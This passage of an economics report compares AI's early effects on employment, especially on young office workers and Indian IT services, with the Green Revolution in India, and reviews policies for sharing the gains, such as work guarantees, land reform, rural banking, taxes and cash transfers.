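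### What has happened to employment so far

AI has not visibly reduced total employment in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those where a language model could do or speed up the largest share of tasks. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* had earlier found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable over the first 33 months after the release.

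Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay did not show the same pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do tasks for them, but there was no such pattern in occupations where users mostly had it help with their own work.

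National survey data show a similar pattern but suggest that different young workers are affected. Dominski and colleagues compared the same occupations in the first halves of 2023 and 2026, scoring their exposure to AI out of 100. When an occupation's score rose by 12 points more than another's, roughly the difference between office jobs and computer jobs, its number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent relative to the other's. Most of the decline was in office and customer service work and among people without a degree. Software and other technical jobs contributed little. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the exposed occupations.

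This fits the finding in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) that unemployment among recent American graduates did not rise significantly in June, July and August 2026, compared with earlier summers. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change this result. However, a graduate who settles for work in a café counts as employed, so the study could miss people who took worse jobs than they would have found a few years earlier.

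### How much of the decline AI explains

Young people usually suffer most when employers stop hiring. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in exposed industries and in others. By the end of 2025, the relative decline for young workers in exposed industries was about 16 percent. In the same industries, it was about 15 percent after the 2001 recession and 18 percent after the 2008–09 recession, when language models could not have been the cause.

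In the earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, but this time their employment held steady or grew. Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the decline to AI from their data, though they cannot rule it out either.

Occupations more exposed to AI also differ from others in how many workers have degrees and how common remote work is. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points when they adjust for the share of workers with degrees. Adjusting for how common remote work is in each occupation removes up to half of the decline that Dominski and colleagues found. These adjustments may also remove part of AI's effect, because AI is best at desk work, which graduates often do from home.

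A better test is to compare employers who use AI with employers who do not. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this in Denmark by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linking the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots earned about the same as similar workers who did not, and the estimates rule out an average difference of more than 2 percent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark as well, but firms that encouraged chatbot use were not responsible for the decline.

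The Danish records end in December 2024. According to Dominski and colleagues, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came into wide use at work in January 2025, and AI agents did in January 2026. The Danish study therefore provides little evidence about the systems that employers use now.

In more recent evidence from France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer permanent contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. Across the euro area, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more expected more employment growth. This may only be because growing firms have more money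 to spend on AI.

Comparing users with non-users can also miss jobs that disappear elsewhere. If a firm with AI wins customers from one without it, the second firm may stop hiring. The comparison would then make AI appear to protect jobs.

These studies suggest that AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some office jobs, but by less than the 19 percent gap implies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) judged that nobody can yet determine the total effect on employment.

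There is already some evidence that AI creates new tasks. In Danish workplaces with AI initiatives, about 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on tasks that arose from the technology, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. Of all users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job, which helps to explain why hours and pay had not changed.

### Indian information technology services

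India's closest case is its information technology industry, which grew by selling the work of Indian engineers to foreign companies at a fraction of Western labour costs. Business Standard's *The great IT reset* (2026) puts its annual revenue at $315 billion and its workforce at nearly 6 million, about 1 percent of Indian workers. AI can now do much of the routine coding, testing and documentation that these firms charge for.

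Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of them, reported 612,724 employees in September 2024 (TCS, 2024). Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat* reports that its workforce then fell from 613,069 to 593,314 between July and September 2025. People Matters' *TCS Q2* quotes the company's head of human resources as saying it had released about 6,000 people, mainly from middle and senior levels. If that figure is right, most of the others presumably left by themselves and TCS did not replace them, although many people took the whole drop of nearly 20,000 as layoffs.

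Dismissals of senior staff are the opposite of what the American data suggest AI would cause. DG Trésor warns that some employers blame AI for redundancies they make for other reasons.

TCS has since started growing again and had 598,056 employees in September 2026 (Dhruvaraj, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026). The table compares it with two of its main rivals. Staff figures come from EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026) for Infosys and IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026) for HCLTech. Revenue growth figures, which exclude exchange-rate changes, come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

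| Company | Staff, September 2025 | Staff, September 2026 | Change in staff (%) | Revenue growth in July–September 2026 on the quarter before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 593,314 | 598,056 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Infosys | 331,991 | 332,542 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| HCLTech | 226,640 | 230,339 | +1.6 | +2.3 |

India's big IT firms have not been shrinking over the past year. Das (2026), in *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*, reports that the top five added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025. The earlier figure was low mainly because of job cuts at TCS. Consultants told Das that the rise did not mean steady demand had returned.

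Entry-level hiring has fallen much further than headcount. Business Standard reports that the industry recruited about 380,000 new graduates a year at its post-pandemic peak and now recruits about 180,000. The industry added a net 445,000 jobs in the year to March 2022 and 135,000 in the year to March 2026. TCS hired more than 100,000 graduates in the year to March 2022, then 40,000 to 44,000 a year, and made about 25,000 offers for the current year.

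These comparisons start in 2021, when companies everywhere were rushing to put their business online and Indian firms hired more people than they turned out to need. That boom ended before ChatGPT existed, and some of the decline since then is a return to normal. The most recent figures are also not all bad. HCLTech took on 6,136 graduates between July and September 2026, compared with 1,056 in the previous three months, though part of the increase may reflect when graduates start work.

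Slow revenue growth could come from AI as well as from weak demand. Suppose AI lets a firm do the same project with a fifth less labour, and the firm cuts its price by 20 percent. If clients respond by ordering 25 percent more work, revenue and employment stay the same. Each engineer would be producing 25 percent more, but an outsider looking only at revenue couldn't tell this firm from one selling the same amount of work as before at the same price.

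Contract prices are therefore better evidence. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts as Clients Demand More* (2026) reports that clients are demanding steep price cuts and that TCS, Infosys and others increasingly tie their fees to results instead of hours worked. Under an hourly contract, a firm that needs fewer hours loses revenue at once. Under a fixed fee, it keeps the saving until the client negotiates a new contract. Executives also told Reuters that they were losing some work entirely because clients were using AI to do it themselves.

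The firms' owners do not seem to be keeping much of the gain so far. In July–September 2026, the operating margin was 24 percent at TCS and 21 percent at Infosys, both unchanged from the previous quarter (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*). If prices are falling while margins hold steady, most of the saving is going to clients, who are mostly in rich countries. During the Green Revolution, an Indian labourer who got no rise in pay could still buy cheaper grain, but an Indian programmer gets little from cheaper software for an American bank.

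AI has probably reduced the demand for junior engineers in India, but no published figures separate its effect from those of weak demand and earlier over-hiring. Researchers could use contract renewals to separate these effects, but they would need to know how many people worked on the same task before and after the firm adopted AI, what the client paid each time, and whether the client then ordered more.

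### What plays the part of land

An input to AI would be like irrigated land in India if its supply could hardly grow and few people owned it. The main candidates are computing power, leading models, data and energy.

Computing power is scarce now but grows far faster than irrigated land did. India's irrigated area increased by about 3 percent a year between 1970-71 and 1990-91. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips in use was growing about 2.3-fold a year. But the industry is very concentrated. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a few American cloud companies own a large share of those in use. These companies can earn high profits as long as demand grows even faster than supply.

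A handful of American and Chinese companies own the leading models. Their advantage is hard to keep, because a rival with enough chips and skilled staff can train a similar model. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable one about four months later. If a company had no new models to sell, its lead would soon be worth little.

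Data is a mixed case. Much of the text and code that developers train on is public, and anyone can copy it. Private data is the most like land of the four, because a rival cannot produce it by spending more money. Only a hospital has its patients' records, and only a bank has its customers' transactions. These records also grow with use, so a company with many customers learns more about its business than a new one can.

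A shortage of electricity can delay new data centres for years, because power stations and grid connections take a long time to build. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity and would use roughly twice as much by 2030. That share is small enough for supply to catch up. Utilities, governments and private generators own the electricity supply, so ownership is much less concentrated than it is for chips. Until supply catches up, though, sellers in places with spare power can charge more for it.

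India can add some of this capacity itself. People Matters reports that TCS plans a $6.5 billion data-centre business with one gigawatt of capacity, and Outlook Business says the company will build it up over five to seven years. The advanced chips will still come from abroad. An opinion article in Deccan Herald argues that when foreigners control the core infrastructure, AI can raise capital's share of income without raising Indian wages in proportion. The argument is plausible, but the article offers no measurements.

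More irrigated fields meant more work for labourers, whereas more computing power lets AI compete with people for more tasks. Suppose a clerk charges 500 rupees to process a set of invoices and AI can do it equally well for 50. The clerk then has to accept about 50 rupees or find other work. If more chips bring the cost down to 10 rupees, chip owners may earn less per task, but the clerk is worse off too. Ending a chip owner's monopoly therefore might not help a worker whom AI can replace, although a labourer would usually have welcomed the end of a landlord's monopoly.

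### The case that users will get the gains

Many economists expect competition to prevent AI companies from keeping most of what their products are worth. If several companies sell models of similar quality, each can win customers by lowering its price, until the price is close to the cost of running the model. Open-weight models limit prices further. A customer who can run a good one for 2 rupees per task will pay 5 rupees for a proprietary model only if it is worth at least 3 rupees more.

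Past prices support this. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of using a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (pieces of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. Prices for the best models have fallen much less, because customers keep moving to newer models that use more computing for each answer.

But the users who gain from cheap AI are mostly employers. The gains reach the public only if competition for customers leads employers to pass them on, and the French survey suggests that many firms expect to keep their prices where they are. Whether workers get a share through higher pay depends on the labour market, and the Danish study found no sign that they had by the end of 2024.

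Competition between AI companies therefore benefits users, but it is not enough for employees. The effect on them depends more on what AI does in their jobs, which is why Acemoglu wants governments to influence the direction of research.

### How fast AI is spreading and where displaced workers could go

High-yielding wheat took about five years to cover a third of India's wheat land. Two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI a little over three years after ChatGPT appeared. Small firms were not far behind, with about 64 percent of those with 20 to 49 employees using it, compared with over 80 percent of the largest firms.

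Such figures exaggerate how much work has changed. A firm counts as a user even if only one department drafts letters with a chatbot, whereas a hectare planted with new wheat grows nothing else that season. Genre and Parpais found that firms used AI mainly in support functions, and only 31 percent of users said they had already seen productivity gains. Firms have adopted the tools quickly, but reorganising a business around them takes longer. Workers therefore have more time to adjust than the headline figures imply, though perhaps less than earlier technologies gave them.

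How quickly people adjust depends on whether they already have the skills that growing industries need. Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Will Benefit from AI?* describes a study by Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar of American census data. In the early twentieth century, farm workers could learn factory work in weeks or months, so old and young moved into it quickly and pay gaps widened little. Computer work required more formal education, so the new jobs went mostly to younger people and the economy took much longer to adjust. The researchers think it is too early to know which case AI will resemble.

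Both transitions depended on the growing industries needing people. Factories hired former farm workers to do work that tractors could not. AI is less specialised than a tractor, so a customer service agent who loses a job might retrain as a bookkeeper and find that bookkeeping jobs are disappearing too, because AI can do much of the work.

Dominski and colleagues identify four reasons why a person may keep an advantage over AI, and they suggest where displaced workers could go:

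- The work needs somebody to be physically present, as in building, repair, cleaning and nursing.
- Customers want a person they can trust, for example to look after a small child.
- The law or an institution requires a person to take responsibility, as when a doctor signs a prescription.
- The work depends on judgement that experts have learned through practice and cannot easily write down.

The first two reasons apply to the most jobs. In the United States, the number of young workers has held up in healthcare and service occupations but fallen in clerical ones. Better robots could weaken the advantage of being physically present. The last two reasons mainly protect people who already have qualifications or experience, so they offer little to someone who has just lost a first job to AI.

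Even where jobs exist, pay may fall. Suppose that 10 percent more people look for care work, demand for care does not change, and the elasticities of labour supply and demand are both 0.5, as in the earlier wage examples. Care workers' pay then falls by (0 − 10) / (0.5 + 0.5), or 10 percent. Demand for care would have to rise by 10 percent to prevent this. It might, if populations age or people spend on care what they save from cheaper products. But many families cannot afford more care, and governments fund much of the care that families do not pay for.

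Most Indians work in jobs that a language model cannot do, such as farming, building and running small shops, so AI is unlikely to put most of them out of work soon. The greater danger is that it will close off one of the few routes out of those jobs. The Deccan Herald article argues that entry-level office work has given Indian graduates their first stable, salaried jobs, and that if this work shrinks, graduates will crowd into worse jobs. Unemployment might hardly rise, but pay might stagnate even for people who have never used AI.

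### Which Indian conditions AI meets

The answers in the table describe AI as it was in late 2026. Several could change as models improve.

| Indian finding | Condition it depended on | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small farmers caught up with large ones in planting the seed | People could buy the technology in small amounts, and the things needed to use it became affordable | Yes for basic tools, unknown for data and computing |
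| The seed and irrigation at first increased farm work | More output still needed more human work | Unknown: it depends on prices, demand and how many tasks AI takes over |
| Landowners received most of the extra income from each field | A few people owned an input whose supply could hardly grow | Unknown: ownership of chips is concentrated, but supply is growing fast |
| Farmers spread the seed themselves | Anyone could copy it cheaply and legally | Yes for open-weight models, no for proprietary ones |
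| Breeding suited a country with little land and many workers | Public bodies and foundations paid for research and chose its direction | No: companies lead |
| Cheaper grain helped landless labourers | Poor families spent much of their income on the product that became cheaper | No: they buy little office work or software |
| Farmers' spending created work for other villagers | The people who gained spent their money nearby | Unknown: many of AI's owners and customers live far from the workers it affects |
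| Tractors took weeding work from women, who did not find other jobs | Machines replaced people who had few alternatives | Unknown: clerical hiring of young people has fallen, but unemployment has not clearly risen |
| Pay rose in North Arcot although farms hired less labour | Other work drew people away from farm jobs | Unknown: AI may also do the other work |
| Population growth held down wages | The number of people looking for work grew quickly | No in most rich countries, yes in India |
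| Factories opened where harvests had improved least | The technology raised local wages, which kept employers away | No: studies have not found that AI has raised pay |
| Malaria control helped landless families as well as landowners | The government delivered it free to every house | No: companies decide who gets free access, and to which models |

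## Which public measures shared the gains, and whether they would work for AI

India's measures for sharing the gains from better harvests were more complicated than spraying houses against malaria, and were introduced over almost half a century. Farmers with grain to sell got help at once, but labourers mostly had to wait.

| Measure | Began | Years after 1966 | Who gained most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
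| Guaranteed price for wheat | 1966–67 | 0 | Farmers with a surplus |
| State-led expansion of rural banks | 1969 | 3 | People in villages without a bank |
| Ownership for tenants in Kerala | 1970 | 4 | Tenants, and labourers living on landowners' plots |
| Maharashtra's employment guarantee act | 1977 | 11 | Rural adults willing to do manual work |
| Registration of tenants in West Bengal | 1978 | 12 | Sharecroppers |
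| National employment guarantee act | 2005 | 39 | Rural households willing to do manual work |
| Legal right to cheap grain | 2013 | 47 | About two-thirds of the population |

### A guaranteed price for farmers and cheap grain for buyers

Bandyopadhyay considers the minimum support price the real trigger for the Green Revolution. Borrowing to buy fertiliser is risky if a big harvest might push down the price of wheat. The government's guarantee to buy at a minimum price removed much of that risk, and farmers remained free to sell to anyone else.

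Families that ate their whole crop had nothing to sell at the government's support price. Many small farmers with a surplus lived far from a government buying centre or needed cash before it opened, so they sold to traders for less. In 2015 a committee under Shanta Kumar, a former food minister, reported that only about 6 percent of farmers sold wheat or rice to the government at the support price. This figure understates how many farmers benefited, because large government purchases also raise the price traders pay.

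That higher price hurts labourers, who buy most of their food. The government tried to protect buyers by selling grain cheaply through ration shops, with the treasury covering the loss. Suppose the support price raises the market price from 1.00 to 1.10 rupees a kilo, and a labourer's family eats 60 kilos a month. Its grain bill rises from 60 to 66 rupees. If it can buy 20 of the 60 kilos at a ration shop for 0.70 rupees each, the bill is 58 rupees.

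For many years the shops served cities much better than most villages. The economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera estimated that by 2009–10 cheap grain was reducing the depth of rural poverty (how far poor people fall below the poverty line) by about a fifth. They also estimated that 42 percent of the grain still failed to reach households in 2011–12, down from 54 percent seven years earlier. A 2013 law gave about two-thirds of Indians a right to cheap grain, and since 2023 they have received it free.

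A guaranteed price for office work would be the closest equivalent for people who compete with AI. But a government cannot store unwanted translations and sell them later, as it can with wheat. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested "universal basic compute", which is more like a ration. Everyone would receive a share of an AI system's computing power to use, sell or give away. Grain rations work because every poor family needs food, but most labourers would have to sell their computing power, and its price would fall as companies built more data centres.

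### Banks in villages

In 1969 the government nationalised the 14 largest commercial banks and began pushing them to open branches in the countryside. From 1977, a bank had to open four branches in places that had none for each one it opened in a place that already had a branch.

Burgess and Pande's *Do rural banks matter?* (2005) used this rule to test whether rural branches reduced poverty. Simply comparing states would be misleading, because banks prefer places where business is growing. While the rule applied, from 1977 to 1990, rural branches spread faster in states with few banks, whereas before and after it they spread faster in states with many. If branches reduce poverty, the states with few banks should have done relatively better under the rule and relatively worse before and after it. Burgess and Pande found this pattern and concluded that the branches had reduced rural poverty.

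The method fails if other policies helped the same states at the same time. *Do Rural Banks Matter That Much?* (Buliskeria and Baxa, 2020) describes two such objections. The economist Arvind Panagariya pointed out that the Reserve Bank had required banks to open branches in unbanked places since 1962, so the 1977 rule only tightened an existing policy. Another economist, Anjini Kochar, pointed to a large programme of subsidised loans for the poor that began in 1979. Buliskeria and Baxa also found similar reversals in Burgess and Pande's data for almost any starting year between 1970 and 1984.

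This seriously weakens the original argument, which relies on something changing in 1977 in particular, but it does not show that rural banks were useless. *A note on banking reform and poverty* (Platschorre and Bulte, 2011) found that the expansion reduced the number of poor people but not the rural poverty gap, which suggests that the poorest gained little. People just below the poverty line were more likely to have a shop or a small field that a loan could improve.

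Evidence from later branch expansions is also mixed. Young (2025) found that a 2005 reform encouraging banks to open branches in districts with few of them increased economic growth. *Disentangling the Impact of Financial Inclusion on Households and Firms* (Gupta and Sedai, 2023) found that more branches in such districts reduced poverty among urban households but did not affect rural ones.

Subsidised computing is the AI policy most similar to cheap credit. Through the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024, start-ups and researchers can rent advanced chips for about 65 rupees an hour. Like a cheap loan, this helps people who already have skills and a business to run. It could help small firms compete with large ones, as credit helped small farmers catch up, but it would do little for a clerk who needs a job.

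### Land and tenancy reform

Redistributing land would have shared the scarce factor. The constitution left land reform to the states, and most passed laws they barely enforced. Ghatak and Roy (2007), in *Land reform and agricultural productivity in India*, report that under laws limiting how much land one family could own, officials declared only 1.7 percent of farmland surplus and distributed even less. Owners had registered fields in the names of relatives. They also moved tenants from plot to plot so that none stayed long enough to gain legal rights.

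Kerala and West Bengal were the main exceptions. Kerala had 2.3 percent of India's population but accounted for 23 percent of the tenants who had gained ownership or protection by 2000. Its reform, which took effect in 1970, also let many labourers buy the small plots their huts stood on. West Bengal had about 3 percent of India's land but distributed nearly 20 percent of the surplus land. Left-wing parties led the reforms in both states and relied on the votes of tenants and labourers.

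A new government won power in West Bengal in 1977 and within a year launched Operation Barga, a campaign to register sharecroppers. The law already gave registered tenants a permanent, inheritable right to the land they farmed, if they paid the owner at least a quarter of the crop. Few tenants had dared to claim this right. Under the campaign, officials held meetings in the villages so that tenants could register together in public instead of going alone to an office.

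Before the reform, tenants commonly paid the owner half the crop. Suppose a tenant grew 1,000 rupees' worth of rice and kept 500. If the owner's share falls to a quarter and the tenant works harder because he keeps more of each extra kilo, the crop might rise to 1,100 rupees. The tenant then keeps 825 rupees and the owner's income falls from 500 to 275. The reform makes the farm more productive, but 225 of the tenant's extra 325 rupees come from the owner, who therefore has good reason to resist.

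In 2002, Abhijit Banerjee, Paul Gertler and Maitreesh Ghatak tested the effect of Operation Barga. They found that rice yields grew faster in West Bengal than in neighbouring Bangladesh, even though Bangladeshi farmers adopted HYVs faster. Yields also grew more in the West Bengal districts that registered tenants sooner. Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee later found somewhat smaller gains in village data. They thought the gains came partly from other work by the elected village councils, which the same government had strengthened.

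Elsewhere, announcing a reform could hurt the people it was meant to help. Ghatak and Roy compared 15 states in 1961, 1971 and 1982. Outside West Bengal, the Gini index for farmed land rose by about one point after each additional tenancy law, while the index for owned land did not clearly change. Owners seem to have evicted tenants and farmed the land themselves. The estimate is rough because it uses only 42 observations, but it is consistent with the evictions that followed new tenancy laws in Punjab and Haryana.

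The equivalent for AI would be to give the public shares in AI companies, or to give people rights over the data that make AI systems useful. Companies could respond to the announcement of such a measure even faster than landlords did. Landlords could remove their tenants but couldn't move their land, whereas a company can move its profits, patents and future data centres abroad while a parliament is still debating.

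### Guaranteed work

Maharashtra, the state around Mumbai, began a public works scheme during a severe drought in the early 1970s. Its 1977 law gave every rural adult willing to do unskilled manual work a right to a job. Workers dug ponds and built roads for low pay, so few people with better options applied, and officials did not have to decide who was poor. But the state could keep the guarantee only if it budgeted enough for it. Martin Ravallion, Gaurav Datt and Shubham Chaudhuri found signs that officials rationed the work after Maharashtra sharply raised the scheme's wage in 1988.

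The national employment guarantee of 2005 promised each rural household up to 100 days of work a year, but most received far less. Deccan Chronicle's *MGNREGS Workdays Hit Decade Low of 43 in FY26* (2026) cites official figures showing that the yearly average has stayed between 38 and 52 days since 2008–09.

The best evidence of the public works scheme's effects comes from Andhra Pradesh, where the state introduced biometric payment cards to pay workers sooner and reduce theft by officials. Researchers randomly chose which sub-districts got the cards first, in an area with 19 million people. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023), in *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, found that the change raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14 percent and reduced poverty by 26 percent. About 86 percent of the earnings gain came from outside the scheme,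 because private employers raised wages and hired more people.

Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that employers had held wages down by hiring fewer people, which would explain why they would hire more at a higher wage. Suppose a farmer employs ten people at 100 rupees a day and must offer 105 to attract an eleventh. He would have to pay everyone 105, so the extra worker would cost him 105 plus ten raises of 5 rupees, or 155. If the worker would produce only 130 rupees' worth of grain, the farmer does not hire him. Suppose instead that public works pay 105 rupees. The farmer has to match this for all his workers anyway, so an eleventh costs only 105 and is worth hiring.

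Muralidharan and colleagues also found that businesses outside farming multiplied and hired more people despite the higher wages. Foster and Rosenzweig had found that higher wages kept factories out of prosperous villages. The findings may differ because labourers spent their extra pay in local shops.

The experiment improved an existing scheme, so it does not measure the effect of creating one. Clément Imbert and John Papp studied the scheme's first years across India and found that it raised private wages but reduced private employment. The evidence that the scheme raised wages is therefore stronger than the evidence that it created private jobs.

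The government has since replaced the 2005 act. According to PRS Legislative Research's *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*, the December 2025 bill raised the promise to 125 days of work. But it also made most states pay 40 percent of the cost and let the central government cap its funding for each state, with the state paying for anything above the cap. Sangeetha G (2026), in *VB G RAM G*, expects the states' costs to rise about fourfold, to 353 billion rupees. Poorer states may therefore provide less work than the law promises.

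States must also halt the works for up to 60 days a year during the busiest farming seasons. The government's account, the Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat*, says this will ensure farmers have enough labour. The pause may also lower wages, because labourers lose their alternative to private work when farmers need them most.

The new law took effect on 1 July 2026. Business Standard's *Rural jobs fall in VB-G RAM-G's first month, Centre cites sowing pause* (2026) reports that the scheme provided 55 percent fewer days of work that month than its predecessor had in July 2025, and that 39 percent fewer households sought work. Days of work per household seeking it therefore fell by about a quarter. The government blamed the sowing season and the change of system, and one month is too short to judge the scheme. Prokerala's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore*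 (2026) puts women's share of the work at about 62 percent and average pay at 283 rupees a day, well below the 455 rupees that men earned in casual work in 2025.

Some economists, including Pavlina Tcherneva, want rich countries to guarantee work too. The Indian evidence suggests that this could raise pay even for people who never take a public job, as long as private employers still need them. But employers will use AI wherever it can do the work for less than the guaranteed wage, so the guarantee will raise pay only in jobs that AI cannot do. Finding suitable public work would also be difficult, because an unemployed graduate in Bengaluru is unlikely to want to dig ponds, and designing useful office work for millions of people would be much harder than finding roads to mend.

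### Why support for farmers became hard to withdraw

By the 1990s, farmers had become one of the strongest interest groups in India. The new crops had strengthened farmers' parties, which Dasgupta, in *Technological Change and Political Turnover* (2018), attributes to farmers having more means and more reason to seek political influence. According to Bandyopadhyay, the share of members of the lower house who had worked in farming rose from about 22 percent in the 1950s to nearly 50 percent by the late 1990s. Punjab's government persuaded the national price commission to freeze grain prices when they might have been cut.

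Several states, including Punjab in 1997, made electricity for pumps free or nearly free. A farmer who pays nothing for power has no reason to save water, so Punjab's farmers kept growing rice in a region with too little rain for it. They now pump out more than one and a half times as much groundwater each year as nature replaces. As the water table falls, farmers need deeper wells and stronger pumps, which use more electricity and make free power more valuable to them. The subsidy has also raised the price of land. Someone who bought a field at the higher price would lose money if the subsidy ended, even though the seller received much of the benefit.

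In September 2020, Parliament passed three laws that let traders buy crops outside the regulated markets, made contract farming easier and loosened limits on storing food. Supporters argued that competition would bring farmers better prices. Many farmers in Punjab and Haryana feared that the government would eventually stop buying their wheat and rice. Tens of thousands camped on the roads into Delhi for a year, and in November 2021 the government repealed the laws.

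Labourers found it much harder to organise. They moved between employers with the seasons, often owed money to the landowners who hired them, and could be attacked for asking for more pay, as at Kilvenmani. Bandyopadhyay writes that landowning castes in several states kept armed militias to control Dalit workers. Communist unions did win better pay for farm workers in Kerala and parts of Thanjavur. The 2005 guarantee came from an unusual alliance of activists from Rajasthan, economists and left-wing parties whose votes the new coalition government needed.

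The difference still matters. The government repealed the 2020 farm laws after farmers protested for a year, but it introduced the bill to replace the labourers' work guarantee in mid-December 2025 and Parliament passed it before the year ended. The government could argue that the new law promised labourers more days of work, whereas farmers had seen the 2020 laws as a threat to everything they had.

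If AI follows the same course, its gains may create a group that can defend its advantages more effectively than displaced workers can defend their interests. AI companies can already afford lobbyists. The people who lose most may be graduates who were never hired, who live in many different cities and share no workplace or employer.

### Taxes on AI and public funds

India never found a way to tax the farmers who gained most. The constitution lets only the states tax farm income, and few of them do. In 1972 a committee under the economist K. N. Raj proposed a tax on larger farms based on what their land could produce, but the states did not adopt it. By then commercial farmers already had considerable political influence. This is one reason to tax AI profits before the people who receive them become even more powerful.

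In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI companies might pay around 3 percent of their revenue to the government. Later that year Anthropic published ideas for governments to consider, including taxes on computing or AI output if the technology caused serious disruption.

A tax on revenue is easy to collect, but it takes a larger share of profit from companies that face strong competition. Suppose each task costs 2 rupees to run and the tax is 3 percent of revenue. A company that charges 2.10 rupees would pay 0.063 rupees in tax, or 63 percent of its profit. A company with no serious rivals that charges 5 rupees would pay 0.15 rupees, or 5 percent of its profit. A tax on unusually high profits would better target owners of something scarce, as land taxes do, but profits are easier than revenue to hide or move abroad.

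India has tried taxing foreign technology companies. In 2016 it imposed a 6 percent levy on payments to them for online advertising, and in 2020 it added a 2 percent levy on their online sales. The United States objected to these taxes, and India had dropped both by April 2025. Countries that buy their AI from American companies would probably face the same pressure if they taxed those companies.

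The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that as wages become a smaller part of the economy, governments should first tax consumption more and labour less. They would tax AI systems only later, if those systems came to use much of what the economy produced. Taxing consumption would discourage investment less than taxing AI systems, but poor families spend most of what they earn, so they would need some of the money back.

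Public funds would instead give people a share in ownership. In 2021 Altman proposed that large American companies give a fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. The fund would also receive money from a land tax, and would make payments to every adult. Alaska created a similar fund for its oil money in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce employment overall, though more people worked part-time.

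India has no precedent for such dividends. The nearest measure is a 2015 law that made mining companies contribute to local foundations, which spend the money on the districts being mined. A national fund that paid each of India's 1.4 billion people 1,000 rupees a year, little more than two days' casual pay, would have to pay out 1.4 trillion rupees a year. At a return of 4 percent, it would need to hold 35 trillion rupees, about a tenth of India's yearly output. India would also have to buy its shares in foreign AI companies, because it has no power to demand them.

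### Cash, wage insurance and retraining

India has plenty of experience with cash payments, though not always to the poorest. Since 2018 the central government has promised most landowning farm families 6,000 rupees a year. Landless labourers and tenants who own no land get nothing from the scheme. Officials used land records to identify recipients, which left out the families who had gained least from the new seed. Several states have since begun paying poor women a monthly sum, so there is now a precedent for paying people without land.

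The largest relevant experiment took place in the United States, and OpenAI and Altman provided some of the money. Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Those who received the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours less a week. That reduction matters, but it was small compared with how much the money added to their incomes. The experiment could not show how wages or prices would change if everybody received such payments.

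Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one part of the difference in wages. If a clerk who earned 24,000 rupees a month could find only a job at 16,000, a scheme that covered half the gap would pay 4,000 a month. The United States has offered this to some older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and that the scheme paid for itself.

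India has nothing like wage insurance. Gupta and Singh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Transformation*, note that the country has no unemployment insurance on a meaningful scale and that about 72 percent of its workers are in informal jobs. Officials cannot pay workers half the difference between their old and new wages if neither wage was recorded. A government register now lists over 310 million informal workers, but Gupta and Singh write that "registration is not protection". Wage insurance also does little for young people whom AI prevents from getting a first job, since they have no earlier wage to insure.

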